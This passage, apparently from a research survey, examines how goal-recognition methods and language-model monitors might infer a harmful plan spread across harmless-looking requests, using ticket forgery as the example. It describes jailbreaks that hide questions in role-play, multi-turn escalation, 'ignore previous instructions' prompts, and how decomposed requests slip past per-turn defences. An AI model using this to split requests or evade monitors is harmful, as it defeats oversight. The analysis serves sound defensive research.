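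The random extra steps matter most for an assistant. When the experimenters added about one irrelevant observation for every five real ones, the score for cost comparison fell by more than half. That method has to fit every observation into every plan, so one stray action can distort all the costs. Linear programming held up better, partly because the experimenters set it to allow for errors in up to a fifth of the observations. People who ask an assistant about concert tickets also ask it about dinner, and nobody can say in advance what share of their questions will be irrelevant.

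An assistant also sees only a small part of most plans. With 10 percent of the steps and some noise, linear programming scored 0.49, while cost comparison and landmarks both scored about 0.25. This is a harsh test, because the recognizer typically had only one to three real observations plus one random one. But an assistant has about as little evidence when someone asks it two questions about a long project and one about something else.

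### Do the assumptions hold in a conversation?

These experiments give the recognizer a lot of information that an assistant doesn't have, including a list of possible goals that contains the true one. In the 2010 experiments, the lists averaged between 2 and 20 goals, depending on the domain. A general-purpose assistant would need a far longer list, and the planner would have to run twice for every goal on it.

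The way someone divides the list of goals also affects the answer. Suppose the list includes a fourth goal, checking a second-hand ticket before buying it, with the same costs as writing the guide. With equal priors, the probability of forgery falls from 53 to 38 percent, although the user has done nothing different. Splitting the guide into one for staff and one for fans would have the same effect. Equal priors are therefore not neutral here, because listing more innocent explanations makes forgery seem less likely.

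The recognizer also has to know what the person can do, what they start with and what each action achieves. Ramírez and Geffner extended their method to uncertain situations in *Goal Recognition over POMDPs*, but they still assumed that the observer shares the person's whole model of the world except for the true goal. In a conversation, the starting state includes everything the user already knows and owns. A user who has a good printer and has worked the door at a venue starts much closer to either ticket goal, but the assistant may never find out about these advantages.

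Maynard and colleagues argue that intentions are hard to capture in a hand-made model, and that such models are often biased or wrong. *Heuristic Approaches for Goal Recognition in Incomplete Domain Models* (2018) adapts landmark scoring to incomplete models by counting possible and overlooked landmarks as well as definite ones. This helps when a description of the available actions has gaps, but someone still has to write most of it.

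Costs are a more basic difficulty. Every step a walker takes on a grid adds to the cost of the plan, but typing a question takes a few seconds whatever it is about. If a question costs a tenth of a step, the scrapbook-maker's two unnecessary questions add only 0.2 to the cost of the plan, and the likelihood rises from 0.12 to 0.45. A forger who doesn't ask the assistant can look up the answer with a search engine for about the same effort, so the cheapest plan without the question costs almost the same as the cheapest plan with it. *D* is therefore close to zero, and the likelihood is close to 0.5. The guide's likelihood moves towards 0.5 for the same reason. When all the likelihoods are about equal, the posterior is about the same as the prior, so the conversation barely helps the recognizer identify the plan.

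A designer could base the costs on something else, such as how relevant a question is to each goal. But the designer would then have to judge what forgers and guide-writers tend to ask, and the planner was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

People are also less efficient than the model predicts, even when the costs are clear. Duhamel, Maynard and Kabanza (2020), in *Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition*, used video of a crowded street where pedestrians had five main destinations. Distance is an obvious cost for someone walking, yet the pedestrians' paths were erratic and did not follow the best routes. Someone might change their mind, avoid an obstacle missing from the map, or prefer a longer route. Duhamel and colleagues gave plan costs to a neural network, which learned from examples how much weight to put on them. This predicted people's goals better than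 cost comparison or a neural network on its own. To train such a network on conversations, a company would need many examples in which it knew the user's real goal.

Steps that happen outside the chat don't necessarily prevent recognition, since the planner can fill in gaps. In one set of tests in the 2010 paper, the recognizer had to work out whether someone was making breakfast, lunch or dinner. It received only some of the moments when the person took an object or used an appliance, and none of the larger steps, such as making cereal. Given half or more of those moments, it always had the right meal among its top choices. However, there were only three possible meals, and every object came from the same kitchen.

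The 2009 method can also use missing actions as evidence. If the observer would certainly have seen an action had it happened, the recognizer can delete it from the domain until it appears, which rules out plans that needed it earlier. An assistant can't safely treat unasked questions this way, because the user may have asked someone else.

Planning methods fit better when an assistant works as an agent running commands on a computer network. Each command has fairly well-defined requirements and effects, and the log records it exactly. The 2010 experiments included a simulated intruder with nine possible actions on each machine. Given 30 percent of the intruder's steps, the recognizer always had the true goal among its top choices, usually as the only one. But every candidate goal was an attack, so the tests didn't cover security testers, and neither does the ATT&CK catalogue.

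## Bayesian inverse planning, with words as evidence

Bayesian inverse planning infers a person's goal from their actions by working out which goal would have led a planner to choose them. It gives a probability to each choice based on the options the person had at that moment, whereas Ramírez and Geffner's cost comparison scores all the observed actions at once, using only the best plan that contains them.

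Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, gave the method the form that later systems build on. The probability that a person with goal *G* takes action *a* in situation *s* is

$$P(a \mid s, G) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_G(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_G(s,a')}}$$

Here *Q* is the value of the action, which is minus the expected cost of reaching the goal if the person starts with that action. The sum runs over every action open to them. As before, *β* sets how strongly people prefer lower-cost routes.

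Suppose a walker at a corner can turn left or right. The left turn is two steps shorter for reaching goal A, and the right turn is two steps shorter for reaching goal B. With *β* at 0.5, a walker who wants A turns left 73 percent of the time, so a left turn multiplies the odds that the walker wants A by 2.7. With *β* at 2, that walker turns left 98 percent of the time, and a left turn multiplies the odds by 55.

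To get a posterior, the recognizer multiplies the prior by the probability of each action in turn:

$$P(G \mid a_1,\dots,a_n) \propto P(G)\prod_{t=1}^{n} P(a_t \mid s_t, G)$$

This also corrects the cost comparison's error with equally good routes. Four such routes that start with different steps each get a probability of 0.25 instead of 0.5.

### Do people infer goals this way?

Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants 99 animations of an "alien" moving around a room towards one of three marked places, A, B or C. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. Each animation stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each place was to be the alien's goal.

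Participants considered what the alien could have done but didn't. If it walked around a wall that had a gap, they thought B was unlikely, because an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap. If the wall was solid, the same path gave them no reason to think A more likely than B.

The researchers compared these ratings with four models. In a second experiment, another 16 people watched a longer stretch of each path and then rated what the alien had in mind at an earlier point. The table gives the correlation between each model and the average ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement:

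| What the model assumes | Ratings along the way | Ratings in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| One final goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Only the latest move matters | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The rule in the last row, which looked only at the latest move, did almost as well as the best model because the latest move usually revealed the goal. This is some evidence against the view that people need elaborate inference to guess a goal. But the rule failed on a small group of animations where the recent moves fitted A and B equally well and only the earlier route favoured one of them. In some of these, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the rule rated them about the same. An assistant faces much the same problem with a decomposed request, since the latest question fits many goals and any useful evidence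 is in the earlier ones.

The best model assumed that the alien could change its goal, so it gave older moves less weight. An assistant needs to do something similar, because a user who asked about tickets on Monday may be working on a different project by Friday. But the faster the assistant discounts old requests, the less it can learn about a plan that the user pursues slowly.

These correlations measure agreement with people, who can be wrong about each other's goals. The task was also easier in some ways than interpreting a conversation, because the participants could see the whole room and knew there were only three places to go.

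### People who plan badly

In Baker and colleagues' model, mistakes are random slips that can happen at any step, but many real mistakes come from not thinking far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a person who looks a few steps ahead, acts on an incomplete plan, and plans again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The amount of thinking varies randomly from one round of planning to the next.

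One of their puzzles has three gems behind locked doors, and each key works only once. A player who wants the blue gem uses a key on the nearest door without noticing that the gem needs two other keys, and can then never reach it. A recognizer that looks for the shortest plan that includes these moves and reaches the blue gem won't find one, so it can't identify the true goal. If it allows for short-sighted planning, the wasted key is good evidence that the player wanted the blue gem. A forger who prints 50 copies and only then asks about watermarks has made the same kind of mistake, so the order of the questions shouldn't count much in their favour.

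Sequential inverse plan search keeps a collection of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. When it observes a new action, it extends any plan that has run out of steps and gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the action. If too few guesses still carry much weight, it drops low-weight guesses and copies high-weight ones. Because it extends plans only when needed, it never has to work out a complete plan for every goal in advance.

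On ten gem puzzles, six of them with detours or failures, the program's probabilities had a correlation of 0.89 with people's average judgments. A version of inverse planning that modelled mistakes as random slips had a correlation of 0.51. When a player turned back to fetch a forgotten key, that version treated the change of direction as random and kept giving the wrong gem a higher probability. Only eight people took part, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

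Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested the program on simulated computer intruders with 20 possible goals. The program ranked the right goal first 65 percent of the time after a quarter of an intruder's actions, and 87 percent of the time after half. Some of these intruders planned perfectly, and the others made mistakes generated by the same model that the program used to interpret them, so the test was about as favourable to the program as it could be. When five people solved the gem puzzles, the program correctly identified which of three gems was the goal 79 percent of the time after three quarters of the moves.

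The researchers expected governments, militaries and the security industry to adopt mature versions of this technology for surveillance. They warned that detecting "suspicious intent" may seem harmless in itself but has to be judged in light of who is already policed too heavily.

### From movements to words

An assistant mostly reads what people type, so inverse planning is useful to it only if words can take the place of movements. One way is to translate the words into a form a planner can use. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, wrote 18 descriptions of a game show in which a contestant heads for a gold, silver or bronze trophy. A language model, GPT-3.5, turned each description into code for the map, the rules and the contestant's actions, and an inverse planner inferred which trophy the contestant wanted.

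In one description, the gold trophy is two steps east of Alice, the silver is three steps south and the bronze is five steps south. Alice walks four steps south. She has passed the silver, so people concluded that she wanted the bronze, as did NIPE. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, when asked directly, both favoured the silver. Across all 18 descriptions, NIPE's answers correlated at 0.93 with the average ratings of 46 participants, compared with 0.66 for GPT-4 and 0.10 for GPT-3.5. Both language models date from early 2023, and current ones would probably do much better.

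Like the cost and landmark methods, NIPE needs a model of the world, which is much easier to write for doors and keys than for ticket holograms and resale sites. The words in these tests came from a narrator who reported what Alice did, whereas an assistant hears from Alice herself.

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes CLIPS, a system for assisting a person who both acts and speaks. CLIPS assumes that the person has worked out a joint plan for themselves and the assistant, and asks for help with some of the next steps. In one household task, the person puts three plates on a table and asks, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The request doesn't include a number, but the assistant can infer from the plates that the person wants three of each.

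For each possible goal, CLIPS works out which instructions the person might want to give. A language model scores how likely the person would be to use their exact words to give each instruction. CLIPS weights each score by how likely the instruction was in the first place, adds up the results, and multiplies the total by the probability of the person's actions, so that both words and actions count as evidence about the same plan. Like Goldman and colleagues' model, CLIPS leaves its own actions out of the evidence, so an assistant that has stood still won't conclude that the person must want something that requires no help.

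The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 gem puzzles, this time with four gems, and 25 household problems with 6 to 12 possible goals. The table gives the average probability that each method assigned to the true goal:

| Evidence | Gem puzzles | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and words (CLIPS) | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Human participants | 0.67 | not tested |
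| GPT-4V, a model that reads images | 0.29 | not tested |

Random guessing among the four gems would give 0.25, so the actions alone barely helped in those puzzles. They became useful when they settled what an ambiguous instruction meant. In a chat window, an assistant usually has only the user's words. When it works as an agent inside someone's files, it can also see what they have already made.

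CLIPS also assumes that the speaker wants help with the plan and chooses words that will get that help. Someone who hides a goal by making uninformative requests breaks this assumption, and so does anyone who asks a question out of idle curiosity.

In *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) use a language model without a planner. They tell the model to role-play a person with a given goal and measure how likely it is to produce the user's words. A request for something sweet, for example, is more likely to come from a person who wants cocoa than from one who wants noodles. The program calculates this likelihood for every goal on its list. For the ticket questions, it would compare how likely a forger, a guide-writer and a scrapbook-maker each are to ask why black ink smudges on glossy card.

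In a test with 20 possible goals, this method picked a correct one 94 percent of the time with a small version of Meta's Llama 3 model, and 88 percent with a larger one. These results are less impressive than they sound, because the goals were rewordings of the five answers to a multiple-choice question, and the "user" gave the correct answer in its original words. The model only had to match a statement with its paraphrase, and never had to infer an unstated purpose.

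Ma and colleagues also built a complete shopping assistant and a simulated household robot, with language models playing the users. In both, inferring goals from likelihoods worked better than asking a language model which goal was most likely. But human judges thought a version that kept no list of goals and acted on the transcript did about as well. An explicit list of goals may still be useful in a monitor, because a person can check it.

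The method also calls for caution when the goal is a crime, because a language model playing a forger may talk like a forger in a film. If it does, a real forger's dull question about printer settings will look more typical of a guide-writer, and the method will count it as evidence of innocence.

### Adding up eight requests

Likelihoods are easiest to combine as odds. The recognizer starts with the prior odds of a harmful plan. For each request, it multiplies the odds by the ratio of the request's probability under the harmful plan to its probability otherwise. If the prior odds are 1 to 10,000 and every request is five times as likely under the harmful plan, four requests multiply the odds by 625 and raise the probability of a harmful plan to about 6 percent. Eight requests multiply the odds by 390,625 and raise the probability to about 97.5 percent.

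With these numbers, a monitor could ignore the first four requests and be nearly certain after the eighth. But the calculation assumes the requests are independent, and successive questions on one topic almost never are.

For example, suppose a user with the harmful plan has a 50 percent chance of asking each question, and harmless users have a 10 percent chance on average, which gives the ratio of five. But suppose the 10 percent is an average over two groups. One harmless user in five is interested in the topic and has a 50 percent chance of asking each question, and the other four never ask about it.

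The first question still multiplies the odds by five, because it rules out everyone who has no interest in the topic. After that, only harmful users and interested harmless ones are left, and both are equally likely to ask the remaining seven. Those seven questions are worth nothing:

| Requests so far | Treated as independent | With a shared interest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 4 | 5.9% | 0.05% |
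| 6 | 61% | 0.05% |
| 8 | 97.5% | 0.05% |

In both columns, each request taken alone is five times as likely under the harmful plan. A company that measured the ratio for each type of request and multiplied the ratios together would estimate a 97.5 percent probability of the harmful plan for a user whose real probability is about one in 2,000.

This is an extreme case, and harmful users will usually differ from interested harmless ones in some way. Suppose instead that one harmless user in four is interested and has a 40 percent chance of asking each question. The first ratio is still five, but each later one is only 1.25, and eight requests raise the probability to about 0.24 percent. To raise it much further, the monitor needs questions that distinguish a forger from other people interested in tickets.

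The correct calculation asks how likely each request is given the goal and everything the user has already asked:

$$P(o_1,\dots,o_n \mid G) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(o_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_{t-1}, G)$$

Ma and colleagues' method can take earlier messages into account, because the language model reads the whole transcript before it scores the next message. After seven questions about tickets, an eighth is unsurprising whatever the user's goal, so it is weak evidence for any particular one. The method still has to compare the user's messages with what a harmless person interested in the topic would ask. If the only alternative to the harmful plan is an average user, the method will count the user's interest in the topic as evidence of the harmful plan.

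Small errors in the ratios also build up. If the true ratio is three and the requests are independent, eight of them give a probability of 40 percent, not 97.5. The calculation also starts from prior odds of 1 to 10,000, which somebody has to estimate. The gem puzzles avoid this problem by treating all the gems as equally likely at the start, and NIPE only gives closer trophies a higher prior.

### When the true goal is not on the list

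The posterior always adds up to 100 percent over the goals that the recognizer considers, so a goal can get a high probability even if it explains the evidence badly. Suppose a user is printing a souvenir ticket as a birthday present, but the recognizer considers only forgery and the anti-fraud guide. If the user's questions have a likelihood of 0.002 under forgery and 0.0005 under the guide, equal priors make forgery 80 percent probable. If the recognizer also considers the souvenir, with the same prior and a likelihood of 0.1, the probability of forgery falls to 2 percent.

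Ma and colleagues address this by adding a candidate called the "Unspecified Goal", for which the language model plays a person with no stated goal. If this person would be more likely to say the user's words than anyone else on the list, the program prompts a language model to propose new goals. In the multiple-choice test, adding this candidate lowered accuracy by only one or two percentage points.

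That works when every listed goal is far from the truth, but it is less reliable when a wrong goal is close to the right one. Questions about card, ink and holograms are more likely to come from a forger than from someone with nothing particular in mind, so questions about the birthday present would never trigger the search for new goals.

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that keeps proposing new goals as it watches someone act. The researchers tested it on a game in which people watch someone stack lettered blocks and guess the word being spelled. The word could be any English word of three to eight letters, which left between 145 and 807 possibilities in each round. After every move, the program generates a few words that would complete the letters stacked so far, then checks how well each one explains all the moves. If someone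 puts I on top of N and K, "pink" is an obvious guess. If they then put T on top of P, "pink" becomes unlikely, because they would have to take the T off again to spell it.

In the check, the program divides each word's score by the probability of having proposed it, so a word gets no extra credit for being easy to propose. This correction would matter a great deal for an assistant. A language model that reads questions about tickets and printers might propose forgery far more readily than a birthday present, and without the correction, a recognizer could overestimate the probability of forgery for that reason alone.

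A hundred people played the game. The program came closest to their guesses when it considered two new words at a time. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, it scored 0.35, compared with 0.31 for a full calculation over every possible word and 0.30 for guessing without the check. Half of the participants matched the other half at only 0.44, which left little room for any method to score well. In some rounds, the first few moves suggested a wrong word, and people tended to keep guessing it after later moves had made it unlikely. A human reviewer who suspects forgery at the start could easily do the same.

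### Different goals, same behaviour

Inverse planning infers people's goals from their actions by assuming something about how people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't justify any such assumption. They treat behaviour as the product of two hidden things, what a person wants and their habits for turning wants into actions. For any behaviour and any goal, some set of habits would lead a person with that goal to behave that way.

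The proof takes one line, because the habits can be "do this, whatever you want". Someone who asks the four ticket questions may be a forger who plans well, a person who would ask those questions whatever they wanted, or a person who wants to stop forgery but always chooses the action that most helps forgers. The last two explanations are absurd, but they fit the four questions perfectly and would fit any further questions too. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so collecting more observations can't help.

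The usual way to rule out absurd explanations is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the goal and the habits adds almost nothing to the program, so the explanation that a person sensibly pursues a goal is about as simple as the explanation that they perversely pursue its opposite. An explanation in which the person would act the same way whatever they wanted is among the simplest of all. A realistic account of human behaviour is probably much longer, because it has to include the particular ways people go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but don't prove it, and the whole result depends on measuring length in a reasonable programming language.

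People do manage to judge each other's goals, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation, which the paper calls normative assumptions. One of these is noisy rationality, the assumption that people tend to choose actions that further their goals. It rules out the perverse guardian of ticket security.

A milder form of the problem remains even under that assumption. Suppose one question is a direct step for a guide-writer but a three-step detour for a forger. With *β* at 2, a forger is about 400 times less likely to ask it than to take a direct step, so the question almost rules out forgery. With *β* at 0.1, a forger is still 74 percent as likely to ask it as to take a direct step, so the question is only weak evidence. Whether the system attributes a conversation to a competent guide-writer or a muddled forger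 therefore depends on how muddled the designer expects forgers to be. CLIPS treats *β* as unknown and estimates it along with the goal, but a handful of questions is too few to reveal much about both.

People also make systematic mistakes that no value of *β* describes. An anxious user may ask the same thing five times, and a recognizer that expects only random mistakes will treat each repetition as new evidence of what they want. A company could study how forgers behave from cases where an investigation independently established the goal, but those cases include only forgers who were caught, and they may well be more muddled than the rest.

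## Language models as recognizers

Plan libraries, planners and inverse planning all need someone to supply a model of what people do and why. A language model has already learned much of this from its training text, including what forgers need and what anti-fraud guides cover. It might therefore be able to recognize a plan without a supplied model, by reading the requests and naming the most likely purpose.

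### Formal goal-recognition problems

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, from May 2026, is the most direct test so far. It tested four language models on problems from four domains: stacking lettered blocks, a simple campus setting, deliveries by truck, and robots at a dock. The baseline was the landmark method, which two of the paper's four authors had helped devise. Each prompt contained the rules for every action, the starting situation, the candidate goals and the observed actions in order. The model had to score every goal, return the goal or goals with the highest score, and then explain its answer. An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those returned.

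GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's strongest model at the time, and GPT-4o was an older one. GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-9B are small models that anyone can download.

| | Accuracy, 10% of actions seen | Accuracy, 30% seen | Accuracy, all seen | Goals returned, 10% seen | Precision, 10% seen | Precision, all seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 45% | 59% | 99% | 1.3 | 39% | 89% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 69% | 97% | 4.9 | 28% | 94% |
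| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 37% | 79% | 4.6 | 15% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 32% | 45% | 4.1 | 16% | 32% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% | 7% | 25% | 0.1 | 3% | 24% |

With 10 percent of the actions, GPT-OSS-20B included the right goal more often than the landmark method did, mostly because it returned more goals. The block problems had about 20 candidate goals each. GPT-OSS-20B returned 6.6 of them on average and included the right one 63 percent of the time, compared with about a third of the time for 6.6 random picks. The landmark method returned only 1.3 goals on average and included the right one 44 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent for random picks. Precision corrects for this difference by dividing the credit for a right answer by the number of goals returned. Without that correction, a monitor that returned "forgery, a guide, a scrapbook, a souvenir or a school project" would be scored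 as accurate for almost any user who asked about tickets, even though the list would be useless.

GPT-5.4 became less accurate when given 30 percent of the actions instead of 10 percent. It shortened its list of possible goals from an average of 4.6 to 2.0, and often removed the true one. On the dock problems with 10 percent of the actions, it did slightly worse than picking at random.

GPT-4o was no more accurate when it saw the whole plan than when it saw a tenth of it. The researchers conclude that it relied on its prior associations and barely used the evidence. It scored 100 percent on the campus problems regardless of how much of the plan it saw, but these problems had only two candidate goals, and when it saw the least of the plan, it returned an average of 1.9 of them.

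Surprisingly, a small model, GPT-OSS-20B, clearly beat GPT-5.4. One likely reason is that it wrote more. The prompt asked for scores before the explanation so that the explanation wouldn't influence them. But GPT-OSS-20B produced between 7,000 and 11,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per problem, compared with about 1,200 for GPT-5.4, so it very probably worked through the problem before giving any scores. GPT-5.4 might have done much better with more room to reason.

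The explanations often didn't match the scores. GPT-4o wrote that none of the candidate goals mentioned a certain block when several did, and in another case it called a block important and then ignored it when scoring. GPT-5.4 narrowed one problem to four goals, including the right one, and then chose a wrong one. In another problem, it was given every action and still worked out the wrong final stack. Similarly, a monitor's explanation for flagging a user may have little to do with why it flagged them.

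All four models also tended to neglect goals in the middle of the list, and GPT-4o favoured the first one. The position of forgery in the list could therefore affect whether a model identifies a user as a forger. A designer can reduce this problem by shuffling the list several times and averaging each goal's scores.

The prompt contributed to some of the failures because it didn't include a warning that actions might be missing. A person can't stack a block without first picking it up, so a gap in the record makes the remaining actions look impossible. GPT-OSS-20B sometimes reasoned around such gaps and sometimes scored every goal equally. Qwen 3.5-9B labeled some sequences impossible and gave no answer, and in many other cases it returned nothing.

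These results are a poor guide to how well an assistant would do in conversation. Like the planning methods, the models had an easier task than an assistant would, because they were given the candidate goals and complete rules for every action. But the test was also harder in one way, because general knowledge about people can help a language model work out why someone is asking about ticket holograms, but not which stack of letters someone is building. GPT-5.4 also has several successors now, which would probably do better, though nobody seems to have published the same test on them.

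### What benchmarks mean by intent

Most tests with ordinary language examine whether a model understands what the user wants from it, which is narrower than what the user plans to do with the answer. In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2025) define a model as understanding intent if its answers stay the same when the user rephrases a request and change when the user wants something different. For example, if someone asks the price of printing 50 posters, the answer should change if they ask about 500, but not if they write "what would I pay for" instead of "how much are".

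They measure this by splitting the variation in a model's answers into three parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(v) = \operatorname{Var}(\operatorname{E}[v \mid I]) + \operatorname{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(\operatorname{E}[v \mid p] \mid I)\big] + \operatorname{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(v \mid p)\big]$$

Here *v* is a numerical answer, *I* is what the user wants and *p* is the exact prompt. The first part is the variation due to differences in what users want, the second is the variation due to phrasing, and the third is the variation between answers to the same prompt. The second part would be zero for a model that perfectly understood what users want.

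Kunievsky and Evans used estimation questions about topics such as travel, health and personal finance. Each question came in 12 versions with different details. They made 10 phrasings of each version by translating it through several languages and back into English, and asked the models each phrasing 25 times. Five open models from the Llama and Gemma families gave almost 1.8 million answers in total. Differences in what the user wanted accounted for about 20 percent of the variation in answers for the two smallest models, and about 50 percent for the other three. The larger models were also more sensitive to phrasing. A Gemma model with 12 billion parameters did nearly as well overall as a Llama model with 70 billion, so size alone doesn't explain the differences between models.

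A forger and a guide-writer who type the same question have the same intent under this definition, because they want the same answer. A model could therefore get a perfect score without being able to identify either person's plan. The test is still relevant to recognition, because a recognizer that is highly sensitive to phrasing could reach different conclusions about two users with the same plan. Kunievsky and Evans point out that phrasing often correlates with dialect and education, so such a model may treat some groups worse than others.

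Conversations add the difficulty that people change what they want. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, turned existing test problems into conversations of up to seven turns. A simulated user reveals details gradually, revises some of them, and switches from one task to a related one. The last turn always arrives at the original problem, so the original answer key still works. This table gives the percentage of problems that three of the models solved:

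| | Maths, all at once | Maths, evolving | Database queries, all at once | Database queries, evolving | Coding, all at once | Coding, evolving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99 | 81 | 80 | 71 | 86 | 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 | 82 | 75 | 72 | 86 | 84 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 97 | 80 | 75 | 68 | 86 | 72 |

A model can understand the user and still get the final answer wrong. Tack and colleagues therefore also asked GPT-5.1, an older model, to state the user's current intent after each turn of the maths conversations. It was right 98 percent of the time after two new details and 96 percent after two revisions, but only 82 percent after two changes of task.

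In a separate test on database queries, GPT-5.5 received a reminder at every turn of exactly what the user had asked for so far. In conversations where the user switched tasks, the reminders raised its score from 65 to 75 percent, still below the 80 percent it reached when it got the whole problem at once. So the model had trouble keeping track of the user's intent, and some trouble acting on it when earlier, outdated requests were still in the conversation.

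The weakness in handling changes of task is the most relevant result here, because a request split into parts looks like a series of separate tasks. But the simulated user announces every change and names the new task, while the forger in the ticket example never mentions the task that connects the four questions.

Other benchmarks use similar words for different abilities. In *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026), inferring a "hidden intention" means filling in details that the user gave several messages earlier, or working out what "it" refers to. In *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), models choose from a set of categories to label the user's "latent intent", an unspoken motive or psychological need. A model could do well on both benchmarks without being able to recognize a plan spread over separate requests.

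Models can also misread a user's plan by treating a rejected idea as if it still applied. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) found that mentioning a change and then rejecting it can be enough to cause this error. For example, someone writing a guide might type "I could print a sample fake for the training day, but no, photos will do". A recognizer with this weakness would continue as though the user were making a fake.

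### Stating the purpose before answering

Some methods make an assistant state what the user is trying to do before it answers. *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) takes this idea partly from Allen and Perrault's work on dialogue, which produced the model of the train station clerk. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a harmful answer past a model's safety training, often by hiding the harmful question in a story or role-play. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the story distracts the model from the question.

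Intention Analysis has two stages. The first asks the model to identify the essential intention behind the prompt, with attention to safety, ethics and legality. The second gives the model its own analysis and tells it to answer the prompt while keeping strictly to its safety policy. The method requires no extra training. This table shows what happened to four of the eight models in the tests:

| | Successful attacks, before → after | Win rate on ordinary requests | Seconds per prompt |
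|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% → 3% | 66% → 64% | 10 → 17 |
| Llama3-8B | 14% → 0.1% | 79% → 70% | 7 → 11 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 60% → 4% | 86% → 79% | 168 → 198 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% → 0.2% | 80% → 77% | 6 → 8 |

Zhang and colleagues say that the method doesn't significantly reduce helpfulness, but the win rate of Llama3-8B fell by nine percentage points and that of DeepSeek-67B by eight. Llama3-8B was already fairly safe, so it lost a lot of helpfulness for a small gain in safety. Most of the ordinary requests in the tests were also far from anything harmful, so the results give little indication of how often the method would make a model suspect a security tester or someone writing an anti-fraud guide.

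The researchers also tried combining the two stages in a single prompt to save time. On one set of attacks, Vicuna-13B let through about 1 percent with either method. ChatGLM-6B, a weaker model, let through 39 percent with the single prompt and 6 percent with two stages.

It's less clear how much of the gain comes from recognizing the user's purpose. Most of the models correctly described over 90 percent of the harmful intentions in one set of attacks. But when the researchers replaced the stated intention with "[secret]" or random text, fewer than 10 percent of attacks succeeded, still far below the rate without the method. They attribute this to the format of the exchange. A plain reminder to behave safely can't explain the whole effect, because it only reduced the attack success rate on Vicuna-7B to 48 percent. The extra step may mainly interrupt the story in the prompt, which would fit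 the researchers' finding that the model's attention to the jailbreak text was much lower afterward.

A model can also recognize a harmful purpose and still give a harmful answer. MPT-30B, an older open model, identified nearly all the harmful intentions in these tests but gave harmful answers in up to 19 percent of cases.

*Reactivating Alignment* (2026) tested Intention Analysis on two somewhat newer models. Overall, it protected them about as well as the paper's own method, or slightly better, but it did badly against complex prompts that tell the model to ignore its previous instructions and play a character. Those previous instructions include the one to analyse the user's intention. Using a separate model for the analysis can avoid some of this problem, though that model also has to read the manipulative text.

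The more basic limitation for decomposed requests is that Intention Analysis is designed to find a harmful question hidden in the prompt. "Why does black ink smudge on glossy card?" contains no hidden question, so even a perfect analysis would conclude only that the user wants to stop black ink from smudging.

### Working backwards from the answer

Sometimes a harmful purpose is easier to see in the answer than in the request. Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional Intention Inference Enhances LLMs’ Defense Against Multi-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, therefore check both. Before the assistant answers, a model reads the request, infers the intention behind it and decides whether to refuse. If it accepts, the assistant writes an answer, which the model also reads. It infers what someone who wanted that answer might be trying to do, and decides again whether to refuse.

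Tong and colleagues tested this on 144 conversations from a collection in which people had tried to break a model's safeguards over several turns. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded against an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 58 percent of the time. The two checks reduced this to 1.4 percent, or two conversations, compared with 14 percent for the best of seven other defences. On two easier collections, the success rate fell from 16 to 2 percent and from 5 to 0.5 percent.

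The first check stopped most plainly worded harmful requests. Role-play prompts usually got past it, but the second check caught them by the answers they produced. When a conversation escalated gradually, both checks often let everything through, but the final answers were rarely harmful. The researchers attribute this to attackers toning down their requests so much to avoid refusal that the answers no longer served their purpose.

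The method preserved most of the assistant's usefulness on ordinary requests, but it requires two extra model calls for every request it accepts. An assistant that writes long answers would also have to hold each one back until the second check finished, or risk having to withdraw text the user had already seen.

The method is meant for long conversations, but its first check covers only the latest request and its second covers only the latest answer. The second check does draw on some of the history indirectly, because the assistant has read the whole conversation and its answer may reflect earlier turns. For example, if a user has already described making fake tickets, an answer about ink might mention the tickets.

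This was enough in the tests because each attack had to end with an answer that was harmful in itself. In the ticket example, all four answers are harmless, so both checks would allow all four turns. Checking the whole conversation is an obvious improvement, and separate monitors can do it.

### What the developers test

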